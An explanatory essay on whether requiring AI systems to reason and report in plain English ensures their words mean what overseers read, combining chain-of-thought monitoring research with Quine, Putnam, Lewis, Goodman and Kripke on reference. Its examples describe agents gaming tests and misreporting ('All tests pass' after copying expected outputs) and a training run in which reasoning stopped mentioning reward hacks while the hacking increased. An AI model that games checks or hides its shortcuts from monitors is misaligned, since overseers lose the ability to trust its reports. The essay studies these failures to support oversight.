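# Does Requiring AI Systems to Speak Natural Language Guarantee That Their Words Mean What We Read?

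## What does the requirement to use natural language promise?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in and produce text. Many now also write software, run commands and send messages to one another, sometimes for hours before a person checks on them. One way to oversee such systems is to impose a natural-language requirement, a rule or design choice under which an AI system must reason, report or communicate in ordinary human language. An overseer, either a person or another AI system acting for people, then reads the result to judge what the system is doing. Reading helps only if an English sentence from the system means what it would mean from a human colleague. The argument that it does begins with how the system learned English.

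### How a language model learns from human text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous amount of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. After "the kettle began to", for example, people write "boil" or "whistle" far more often than "vote". Where the model gave the actual next token a low probability, the program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to raise that probability. Nobody supplies definitions, so the model learns the word "boil" only from the places where people used it. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a data sheet for one such model, the pretraining material included publicly available web documents and program code, as well as images, audio and video.

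Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. The developer gathers example texts, typically an instruction paired with a good response, and trains the model further to imitate them, just as it learned to imitate text in pretraining. This mostly changes which of the web's many ways of writing the model uses. A model that might have continued a question with five more questions, as an exam paper does, now answers it.

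In reward training, the model produces several attempts at a task instead of copying text, a scorer gives each attempt a number, and the training program makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. What the model learns therefore depends on the scorer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores track which responses people preferred, so an answer in strange English tends to lose. For reasoning models, developers rely heavily on scores for the outcome alone, such as whether a sum is right or the code runs. (Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists reinforcement learning that draws on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data.) Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that before reasoning models, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that people had written or judged. Training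 on outcomes lacks that pressure, they say, and might no longer favour legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow a text. The sense of "boil" that the model learned in pretraining does not vanish at this stage, but the outcome score does nothing to preserve it.

### What a chain of thought is

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working one jots down for a hard piece of mathematics: the model can carry a calculation only so far in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give the loop as a formula:

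S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(k) is the whole text so far, beginning with the user's question; M(S(k)) is the single token that the model computes from it; and ⊕ joins that token to the end. Information passes from one round to the next only through the text. Levy and colleagues picture a person in a room with a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each round they may add one word to the board. The person would write down partial results and leave out much of their mental arithmetic, and might well use private abbreviations, since nobody else has to understand the board.

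Korbak and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same loop. They argue that on a hard enough task, the model must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second rests on an observation about training. Pretraining leaves what they call a "natural language prior", a tendency to use the chain of thought much as people use language. They grant that a system could conceivably use its tokens with completely different meanings, but because of this prior, they think current systems do not.

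### What the requirement covers, and who argues for it

The requirement can apply to a model's chain of thought, to the reports an agent gives its user, and to the messages agents send one another. Most of the argument has been about the chain of thought. Korbak and his co-authors, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, make a practical case for monitoring it. Models that exploit a flaw in a task often write in their reasoning that they are doing so ("Let's hack"), and an automated monitor can then flag the run. Their request to developers is fairly modest: to measure how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when making decisions about training and release. If a model's reasoning became harder to monitor, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version. They don't propose an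 absolute rule, and could accept direct supervision of the reasoning if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

The demand grew stronger in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI was using a technique called recurrent depth in its Astra model. The technique runs part of the network several times before producing a token, so more of the calculation happens between the written words. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Ammon News' *OpenAI's new reasoning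 technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research feared a progression towards models that reason almost entirely out of sight, and that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought laws might be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, as Hashim explains, the model still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both co-authored the 2025 paper with Korbak. They largely agree that readable reasoning is worth keeping, but disagree about how much unwritten calculation is tolerable.

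These are proposals and an industry norm, not law. Mowshowitz calls the norm a "taboo". The frontier-AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and in November Winter (2026) was still arguing in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability. Outsiders seldom see the raw text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of thought private, and that OpenAI released a rewritten summary with its geometry result of May 2026.

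Requiring agents to use natural language may do little to make their messages easy to understand. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) retells a Guardian report on simulated towns at Emergence, a New York laboratory, where AI agents began writing "The ledger remembers". They used the phrase more than five thousand times, roughly as a warning that others will consult the record of what one does. Nobody had taught it to them, and much of the conversation around it was impenetrable on a first reading. Yet every word in the phrase is plain English, so it would have satisfied a rule requiring English. People did arrive at an interpretation, so the meaning was hard to recover but not impossible.

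### Four properties of "All tests pass"

Suppose a programming agent is asked to repair a payroll program and writes, "All tests pass." The tests are small programs that run the payroll code on known inputs and compare the results with the right ones. An overseer who reads the message and approves the repair relies on four properties: the message is legible, it is true, it is faithful (it reports the process that actually led the agent to its result), and its words mean what the overseer takes them to mean. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

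Legibility fails if the agent writes "tst 212/212 grn, 0 skp". The line is true, it reports the check the agent ran, and each abbreviation stands for its usual word, but a hurried reader learns nothing from it.

A sentence can use ordinary words and report exactly why the agent stopped, but still be false. Suppose the software that runs the tests has a bug that makes it show success when a test crashes halfway. One test crashes, but the agent sees a clean result, so it stops and writes "All tests pass".

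A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when every test passes. Suppose the agent copied the expected results from the test files and made the payroll program return them. Its chain of thought reads, "All tests pass, so the repair is done." The tests do pass, and "tests" and "pass" have their usual meanings, but the text leaves out the copying that made them pass.

In meaning shift, a familiar word or phrase comes to stand for, or signal, something else. Suppose that during reward training the tests were slow, and the scorer gave full marks whenever the code compiled, meaning that the computer could translate it into runnable form. The model learned to write "All tests pass" whenever the code compiled, and then to continue as one would after a successful compilation. Today the code compiles and the tests also pass. The message is legible, it is true as the overseer reads it, and it reports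 the check that led the agent to continue. Tomorrow the code compiles but three tests fail, and the model writes the same sentence. That message is false in the ordinary sense but true in the shifted one, so meaning shift also complicates judgments of truth and faithfulness, which depend on how a message is read.

In a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a model's written reasoning became less faithful, although its words, as far as one can tell, kept their meanings. The run was not part of any production model, and a penalty on reward hacking (getting the score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) was accidentally applied to the reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking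 rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good reason to think the penalty caused the change.

An overseer who counted the word "hack" in that run would have seen an apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse. This can happen without any word changing its meaning, if the chain of thought describes the code in ordinary terms and leaves out the shortcut. A count of terms cannot rule out that the model sometimes used a euphemism instead, but omission alone is enough to explain the figures.

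### Meaning on the page and role in the model

So far "meaning" has covered several things, and arguments about AI systems go wrong when they confuse them. The reference of a word is the thing or class of things it stands for. In the agent's message, "tests" refers to the payroll project's test programs. The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it is true. "All tests pass" is true if each of those programs reports success when run on the current code. Truth conditions depend on reference, so a reader has to know what "tests" refers to before checking the sentence. If the agent has deleted the two tests that failed, the sentence is true of the remaining tests but false of the set the user had in mind.

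A word's public meaning is what it means in the language community, whoever produces it. "All tests pass" has the same public meaning on a printed sign, in an engineer's email and in a model's output. Words that a model produces also have a role in the model, which consists of what leads the model to produce them and how they then affect its further text and actions. In the story about compiling, the role changed while the public meaning stayed the same, and an overseer who wants to predict the agent's next step needs to know the role.

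Levy and colleagues build their account on a similar distinction between "reasoning tokens", the sequence that the model writes and reads back, and "reasoning text", the same sequence as an English reader understands it. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. At each step the program reads the numbers so far and writes the next one. A second program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It subtracts 10 from each number it reads, does the same calculation, and adds 10 before writing the result. It subtracts 10 again to give the final answer. Both programs always give the right answer, but "15" in the second stands for 5.

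This example proves that a text can serve its producer well under a reading that no outsider would guess. It is not evidence that any trained model does this. The error in the example is also easier to notice than it could be, since anyone who knows the series will see that 11, 11, 12 is wrong. An overseer would see nothing wrong if a model wrote "all tests pass" to mean "the code compiles".

### A guarantee of meaning and good evidence of it

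Requiring a model to write in English doesn't guarantee that its words mean what we read, because a model with the ordinary use of "tests" and a model with the shifted use can write the same sentence. Success at the task doesn't guarantee it either. William Merrill, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, was among the researchers who found that meaningless filler, literally strings of dots, could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Merrill concludes that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the company's model reasons as a human would. He may be right about that model, but that wouldn't show that a chain of thought has to be meaningful.

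Evidence asks for less. It favours the ordinary reading to the extent that one would expect it more if that reading were right than if the shifted one were. Write O for the ordinary reading, S for a particular shifted one, and E for what the overseer has observed. Probability theory then gives

P(O | E) / P(S | E) = [P(O) / P(S)] × [P(E | O) / P(E | S)]

In words, the odds after the observation are the odds before it, multiplied by how much better O predicts the observation than S does. Let E be the fact that the message is fluent English, and let S be the reading on which "All tests pass" signals that the code compiles. Both readings predict fluent English equally well, so the last fraction is about 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose instead that on ten occasions the code compiled, a test failed, and the model did not write the phrase. O predicts this and S predicts nearly the opposite,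 so the odds shift strongly toward O.

Readable English rules out the cruder possibilities, such as a chain of thought that has turned into gibberish. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to track this, using a prompt that has a language model score other models' reasoning for legibility and coverage (roughly, how much of the reasoning behind the answer the text contains). High scores are useful, but a text whose phrases have shifted into other familiar phrases could still score well on both.

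Most of an overseer's confidence therefore comes from the first fraction, the odds before any particular message arrives. The "natural language prior" of Korbak and colleagues belongs here. A model that learned "test" from millions of human sentences probably starts out using it more or less as people do. Whether heavy reward training lowers those odds, and by how much, is an empirical question, as is whether words in reasoning models have already changed meaning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to work to preserve those odds, by intervening in training to keep the reasoning monitorable or by training another model to translate it. The formula also assumes that one of the two readings is correct and the other mistaken, but some philosophers have denied that there is always a fact about which reading is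 correct, even between human speakers.

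## Can behaviour alone fix what a word refers to?

The American philosopher W. V. Quine is the best-known critic of the view that there is always a fact about what a word refers to. In *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (1987), he argues that people learn a language by observing what others say in shared situations and by having their own attempts corrected. He concludes that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what one can gather from overt behaviour in observable circumstances. An overseer who has only an AI system's text and actions is in much the same position as Quine's language learner, so it matters how much behaviour can settle about what words refer to.

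### A linguist without a dictionary

Quine tests this with a thought experiment he calls radical translation. A linguist arrives without an interpreter among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist needs to ask questions as well as listen for more examples. Suppose three sentences of the language mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People volunteer them one at a time, so the linguist never hears two of them on the same occasion, and can't learn just by listening that people would accept "Animal" wherever they say "Rabbit". So the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes each time whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

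That requires recognising which word means yes. If the usual responses are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat back what speakers have just said. People normally agree with their own statements, so if they keep answering "Evet", it probably means yes. If all the later work goes badly, the linguist can reverse this guess.

Quine gives a definition of what such questioning measures. A stimulation is a pattern of input to the senses over a short stretch of time, such as the light that reaches the eyes while a rabbit crosses a clearing. The stimulus meaning of a sentence S, for a given speaker at a given time, is a pair of sets:

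SM(S) = (A, D)

Quine defines a sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker as the set of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it, paired with the set that would prompt dissent. The sets include stimulations that never occur, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. Quine uses stimulations instead of rabbits because a good fake rabbit would also prompt assent, and a real one in bad light might not. If "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning for the speaker as "Rabbit" has for the linguist, the sentences match. The linguist can be right or wrong about whether they match, as with any other hypothesis.

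Questioning also identifies some logical words. An expression that turns every short sentence people accept into one they reject, and the reverse, translates as "not". To go further the linguist must cut sentences into words and guess at English equivalents, and these guesses, which Quine calls analytical hypotheses, are where the trouble starts. As a whole sentence, "Gavagai" matches "Rabbit". As a word it might be true of rabbits. It might equally be true of undetached rabbit-parts, such as an ear that is still on its rabbit, or of rabbit-stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are some of its parts and its current stage. Therefore

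SM("Rabbit") = SM("Undetached rabbit-part") = SM("Rabbit-stage")

and no question about whether "Gavagai" holds will separate them. Pointing doesn't help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

The linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means a whole rabbit or a rabbit-part by pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" To ask the question, the linguist has to translate some local expression as "is the same as". If that expression actually means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who talks about rabbit-parts would say yes, just as a speaker who talks about whole rabbits would if it meant "is the same as". In general, the linguist can keep any of the translations of "gavagai" by adjusting the translations of the expressions around it, such as plural markers, articles and words for identity.

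### Why Quine denies that there is a fact

Quine holds that translation is indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes one of several rival readings the correct one. One could draw a weaker conclusion from the same case, that the linguist can't find out what "gavagai" refers to. That would be underdetermination, where the available evidence doesn't decide between rival readings, even if one of them is correct. A detective with too few clues is in this position, since somebody committed the crime whether or not anyone ever learns who. On Quine's view, the linguist could know everything about how these people do and would behave, and there would still be no further fact about whether they really mean rabbits.

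Quine infers that there is no fact about what a word refers to beyond what behaviour can settle, and this inference depends on his view of reference. George's *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains that, for Quine, to say a foreign word refers to rabbits is to say that translating it as "rabbit" belongs to a translation scheme that fits the observable behaviour. If two schemes fit equally well, neither misses anything a translation was supposed to capture. George adds that Quine mostly assumes this view and doesn't argue for it. Someone who thinks reference is a real relation between words and things, as fatherhood is between people, can agree that both schemes fit the behaviour and still conclude only that the evidence can't show which is right.

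George himself finds the weak point in the notion of assent. Quine needs assent to be something anyone can observe, so it cannot be inner agreement. He once suggested identifying it with activity in the muscle fibres, but observers cannot ordinarily see that. An overseer who questions a model faces a similar problem. If training has made the model agreeable, its "Yes" may show little more than a tendency to write "Yes".

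By 1970 Quine thought that his "gavagai" example had misled readers, who hoped to refute his doctrine of the indeterminacy of translation by solving the example. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he pointed out that "Gavagai" has a perfectly good translation as a whole sentence, and that the example shows at most that the reference of single terms is unsettled. His main argument concerns whole sentences and starts from physics.

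Suppose that two physical theories, A and B, contradict each other but agree about every possible observation, made or not. Quine expects most readers to accept that such pairs can exist. Now suppose the linguist is translating a foreign physicist's work. The linguist matches the physicist's observation reports with English ones and then works up to the theoretical sentences. Since A and B predict the same observations, the linguist can't tell which theory the physicist believes from these reports or from the physicist's response to new experiments. Asking doesn't help either, because the physicist will answer in the language the linguist is trying to translate.

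Simplicity sometimes settles whether the linguist should read the physicist as believing A or B. Reading the physicist as believing A might give short, direct translations, while B requires long, roundabout ones. If neither reading works, the linguist might conclude that the physicist believes something else or has no coherent theory. Quine's case is the remaining one, in which A and B both work but require moderately roundabout translations in different places. The choice then depends on which translation scheme the linguist happened to think of first.

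The linguist Noam Chomsky thought this looked like ordinary underdetermination. All of science goes beyond its evidence, and nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out Quine's reply. Suppose we adopt theory A ourselves, which settles every physical fact as far as we are concerned. We can still translate the physicist as believing A or as believing B. Quine thinks the physical facts fix all the other facts, so if they leave this question open, it has no answer. He doesn't expect brain science to supply one either. A real difference between mental states may well need a difference in mechanism, but it doesn't follow that every distinction we can put into words has a mechanism.

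The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that the premise about physics is unnecessary. The argument reaches its conclusion only if one assumes that correct translation requires nothing more than matching the observation sentences, and with that assumption the conclusion follows without any mention of physics. This seems right, and it makes the argument about as strong as Quine's view of meaning. Quine himself says that readers who think all possible observation leaves only the most speculative physics undecided need accept indeterminacy only there. He thought observation also leaves ordinary talk about ordinary bodies undecided, but a reader who disagrees need not accept that the argument applies to "All tests pass".

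### A permutation of three files

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about reference doesn't depend on linguists or behaviourism, and readers can check it line by line. For example, a computer might hold only three files, with wages in file 1, tax rates in file 2 and bank details in file 3. A very small language has the names "Wages" and "Rates", the predicates "is confidential" and "is newer than", and the expressions "not", "and", "or", "some file" and "every file".

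A permutation is a rule that sends each file to a file and never sends two files to the same one. Let P send file 1 to file 2, file 2 to file 3, and file 3 back to file 1. In the permuted reading of the language, a name that stood for a file stands instead for the file P sends it to, and a predicate that was true of certain files is true instead of the files P sends them to. In the last row below, (1, 2) means that the predicate holds between file 1 and file 2, in that order.

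| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Wages" | file 1 | file 2 |
| "Rates" | file 2 | file 3 |
| "is confidential" | files 1 and 3 | files 2 and 1 |
| "is newer than" | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) | (2, 3), (2, 1), (3, 1) |

"Wages is confidential" is true on the ordinary reading because "Wages" stands for file 1, which is on the list for "is confidential". It is also true on the permuted reading, where "Wages" stands for file 2, which is on the new list. "Rates is confidential" is false on both readings. "Wages is newer than Rates" is true on both, because of the pair (1, 2) on the ordinary reading and the pair (2, 3) on the permuted one. "Rates is newer than some confidential file" is also true on both, because of file 3 on the ordinary reading and file 1 on the permuted one.

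The same thing happens with every sentence of the language. Write I for the ordinary reading and J for the permuted one, n for any name and F for any one-place predicate. Then

J(n) = P(I(n))

J(F) = {P(d) : d is in I(F)}

Since P never sends two files to the same file, I(n) is in I(F) exactly when J(n) is in J(F), so each simple sentence keeps its truth value. The same reasoning covers pairs and "is newer than". Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" also keep their truth values, because these words depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join. If file d makes "Some file is confidential" true on the ordinary reading, P(d) makes it true on the permuted one, and vice versa. The same holds for "Every file is confidential", because it amounts to "No file is not confidential". Three files allow five permutations besides the one that leaves every file in place, and ten files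 allow 3,628,799.

The two readings can still agree on a sentence's truth value when the facts change, if we define the permuted predicate as true, in any circumstance, of the files to which P sends whatever is confidential in that circumstance. Suppose someone publishes the wages. On the ordinary reading, only file 3 is now confidential, so "Wages is confidential" becomes false. On the permuted reading, the predicate is now true only of file 1, while "Wages" still stands for file 2, so the sentence becomes false as well. If the permuted predicate were just a fixed list of files 1 and 2, the sentence would remain true on that reading despite being false on the ordinary one.

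Putnam's *Appendix* to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) proves the general result. An interpretation here settles what each predicate is true of in each possible world, that is, in each complete way things might have been. If some predicate is true of some but not all of the things in at least one world, then a second interpretation disagrees with the original yet makes the same sentences true in every world. Putnam constructs it by choosing, separately for each world, a permutation of the things in that world that changes what some predicate is true of wherever that is possible. In his best-known illustration, "cat" is reinterpreted to refer to cherries in certain worlds, and "A cat is on a mat" remains true in exactly the worlds where it was true before. The truth conditions of whole sentences therefore don't fix what the words in them refer to.

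### Attempts to rule out the rival readings

In a 1975 paper, Gareth Evans looked for evidence of what a word refers to in predication, the way speakers apply one word to what another picks out. Suppose people assent to their words for "white gavagai" when a rabbit is white all over, but not when a brown rabbit has one white foot. If "gavagai" were true of rabbit-parts, the foot would be a white gavagai, and they should assent in the second case too. A defender of the rabbit-part reading can reply that the word for white means "part of a white animal" when it is used with "gavagai". But speakers also use that word with their words for paper and snow, where it can't mean that. Counting words are another problem for this reading, since one rabbit has many parts. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard, whose replies the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, argue that a translator can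 always adjust the translation again, however odd the result.

Evans has a real point against rabbit-parts, since each new combination of words may call for a further repair. He has much less against a permutation. There each thing has exactly one stand-in, so the combinations work out automatically. Let W be the set of white things and R the set of rabbits. Then

P(W ∩ R) = P(W) ∩ P(R)

The stand-ins for white rabbits are exactly the things that are stand-ins both for something white and for some rabbit, so no pattern in how people combine words will distinguish the permuted reading from the ordinary one. The permuted reading is still arguably a poor explanation of how people handle new combinations, because applying it requires finding the ordinary referent first and then following P. That is a good reason to prefer the ordinary reading. Quine would regard it as a practical reason and see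 no further question about whether the choice between the readings had really been open.

Another reply is that causes fix what a word refers to. On this view, if someone saved file 1 under the name "Wages", and a command that contains "Wages" changes file 1, then "Wages" refers to file 1. Putnam answered that any such theory of reference is just more theory. We can add to the small language the sentence "'Wages' refers to the file that changes when one uses it in a command". If we permute "refers to" and "changes" along with everything else, the sentence is true on the permuted reading too.

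Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, finds a mistake in this retort. A causal constraint requires the reading itself to conform to the causal facts, not just to make a sentence about causation true. The permuted reading makes the sentence true but doesn't conform to the facts, because it pairs "Wages" with a file that the command does not act on. Putnam's defender can still ask what the words in this answer refer to, and any reply will contain more words to ask about. Lewis concedes that the defender can't lose an argument with those rules, but denies that this makes the defender right. Lewis seems correct, because a computer opening file 1 follows an entry on the disk, and would do so even if nobody had a theory of how such entries work.

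Lewis also explains why the retort is tempting. If speakers' decisions alone settled what their words refer to, each constraint on reference would be one more decision, stated in words that also needed interpreting. He concludes that something else must help to settle reference. Otherwise, words would refer to whatever made the speaker's whole theory true, and any consistent theory would be true if the world contained enough things. For an overseer, this would be much worse than a permutation. If an agent falsely writes "Rates is confidential", an overseer looking for a reading on which the agent is right could let "Rates" stand for file 3 and leave the predicates unchanged. The sentence would then be true, and by this method no consistent set of statements from the agent could be false.

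Lewis doesn't think causal theories work in every case, so he looks for his constraint in the things that words refer to. Some classes of things share a real similarity, while most are arbitrary collections. His example is a single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. One can refer to this object, but it is a much worse candidate for what a word refers to than the sparrow is. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing good candidates and making what people say come out true. This proposal is usually called reference magnetism, because it treats the more natural properties and things as if they attracted words.

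In the three-file example, magnetism favours the ordinary reading because confidential files have something in common. The permuted predicate is true of a file just when the previous one in the cycle is confidential, whatever the file itself contains. But appealing to magnetism requires substantial metaphysical assumptions. Van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, stresses that one has to believe that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary. It is also doubtful that magnetism solves Quine's original problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as favouring rabbits over undetached rabbit-parts, but Lewis writes in a footnote that rabbit-parts and rabbit-stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

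An AI system may also classify things in ways that no person would find natural. Training might lead a model to use one word for every program that either passes its tests or resembles programs that earned a high score. Lewis's theory allows for this, since it accepts an unnatural meaning when the way speakers use the word gives good reason to. So naturalness gives an overseer some reason to start with the ordinary reading, but not to keep it once the model's usage clearly supports a different one.

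Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, thinks nobody has given a good argument for or against the indeterminacy of translation. He thinks it is a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. He distinguishes macroindeterminacy, where equally correct translations would give a sentence radically different meanings, from microindeterminacy, where only fine details are open. For example, there might be no exact answer to whether "That is a reindeer" covers the same borderline animals every time someone says it, even if all correct translations gave the sentence roughly the same meaning.

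Translation may be indeterminate only to a low degree, partly because translators use more than assent and dissent. Quine has the linguist prefer translations on which people hold sensible beliefs and speak a language simple enough to learn, but he thinks there is no formula for weighing absurd beliefs against an awkward grammar. Bostrom replies that translators do have a standard, though not a very explicit one, which is to attribute whatever is psychologically most plausible given all the evidence. Many strange translations would fail that test. But Bostrom offers the low degree of indeterminacy as his opinion, and the test works best for speakers whose psychology resembles the translator's. An overseer would have to show how far a model meets that condition before relying on the test.

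### Idle and consequential rivals

Overseers don't need to settle who is right about reference. Two readings of a system's language are idle rivals if an overseer should expect the same events whichever reading is right, and so has reason to act the same way. They are consequential rivals if, in some possible circumstance, what the overseer should expect depends on which reading is right.

A full permutation gives an idle rival. Let V(s, w) be the truth value of sentence s in circumstance w. For every sentence and every circumstance,

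V(s, w) on the ordinary reading = V(s, w) on the permuted reading

Suppose the agent writes, "I will delete Wages." On the ordinary reading, "Wages" refers to file 1, and the agent is about to remove it. On the permuted reading, "Wages" refers to file 2, but "delete" is reinterpreted too, so that the agent "deletes" file 2 exactly when it removes file 1. An overseer who wants to keep the wages should back up file 1 on either reading, and no other decision depends on which reading is correct. Every possible observation is also equally probable on both readings, so by the odds formula from the previous section, no evidence can favour either one.

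Quine's physicist example differs from a permutation, which preserves truth conditions. Theories A and B contradict each other, so translating the physicist's sentences one way or the other changes their truth conditions. But the physicist would behave identically on both translations, and every observation would be the same, so these rival translations are idle too.

This applies to people as well as machines. George imagines a man called Smith who speaks English just as Quine does. Quine would hold that one can correctly take Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to something other than rabbits, with suitable adjustments elsewhere. Quine has nothing to investigate about his own word "rabbit", which refers to rabbits because that is how he uses "refers to" in his own language. Critics such as John Searle and Simon Blackburn find it absurd that a speaker's meaning should be open in this way, because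 people surely know what they mean. Whoever is right, an engineer's email allows permuted readings just as an agent's message does, so these readings give no more reason to distrust the agent than the engineer. Donald Davidson compared choosing between such readings to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

The comparison holds only if one converts everything. Suppose "Wages" now refers to file 2, while "delete" and "is confidential" keep their usual meanings. Then "Wages is confidential" is false, and when the agent says it will delete Wages, it deletes the tax rates. The overseer has backed up the wrong file. Similarly, Bostrom observes that two of Quine's translation schemes may each work alone but fail when mixed.

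A system's words mislead an overseer when the overseer reads them differently from how the system uses them, so even a drastic departure from ordinary usage is harmless if the overseer knows about it. Bostrom imagines a program that translates German into English perfectly, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. A secretary could delete those words and have a good translation, though a reader who took them at face value would misunderstand every sentence. Similarly, an agent that used "pass" for "fail" and "fail" for "pass" would not mislead an overseer who knew about the swap.

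A large difference in reference can matter less than a small one. The permutation changed what every name and predicate in the small language referred to without changing any expectation, whereas a question about one borderline case can change what an overseer should do. Suppose the agent writes "All tests pass" when 172 of 212 tests have passed and 40 never ran. English usage may not settle whether a test that didn't run counts as one of "all tests", even among engineers. An overseer who assumes that it does might approve the repair without knowing that 40 tests never ran, so it would be sensible to define the phrase beforehand or ask for the number of tests that ran.

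It also matters whether "All tests pass" signals that the code compiles, and past runs in which the code compiled but a test failed would show whether that reading fits. But an overseer has a finite number of past runs, whereas Quine lets his linguist know, in principle, everything the speakers would say in every situation. If all the code that compiled so far also passed its tests, this reading and the literal one fit the record equally well. There is still a fact about what the model would write if the code compiled and a test failed, and neither Quine's nor Putnam's arguments cast doubt on it.

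## Can a reading fit every case checked and fail on the next?

Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke each posed a philosophical puzzle that shows how two readings of a word can fit every past use and still differ on the next one.

### Grue and quus

Goodman's puzzle concerns prediction. Before a certain time t, a gemologist has examined many emeralds and found every one green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the rival colour word that Goodman invented. In slightly reworded form:

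x is grue if someone examines x before t and x is green, or nobody examines x before t and x is blue

Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is grue as well as green. The notebook therefore fits "All emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "All emeralds are green". But for an emerald that nobody examines until after t, the grue hypothesis predicts blue. (No stone has to change colour. The hypothesis is that the unexamined emeralds were blue all along.)

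Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" as a colour word just because its definition refers to a time. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so for them "green" is the word whose definition refers to a time. Goodman favoured "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in far more past predictions. When two hypotheses have the same record, we choose the one with the better entrenched words. This describes what people do, and Goodman didn't think any deeper justification was available.

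Kripke's puzzle, from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, concerns meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) asks us to imagine someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

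If the person meant quus, the answer that agrees with their past usage is 5. The past sums don't rule this out, since quus gives the same results for all of them. A rule the person once memorised doesn't rule it out either, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words. Nor does it settle the matter that the person was disposed to say 125 all along. Nobody has a disposition to add numbers that are too long to take in, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that the person meant addition, a conclusion Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable".

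An overseer doesn't have to answer that sceptic. If quus differs from addition only for numbers larger than any computer will ever add, the difference will never affect a result. If it differs from 57 onward, the overseer can ask the agent to add 68 and 57 and check the answer. Until someone runs that test, the evidence fits both readings, but there is still a fact about which one is correct.

Grue is a testable alternative to green because, unlike a full permutation, it replaces one word and leaves "emerald" and "blue" as they were. "The next emerald is green" and "The next emerald is grue" therefore have different truth conditions, and after t one of them will turn out false.

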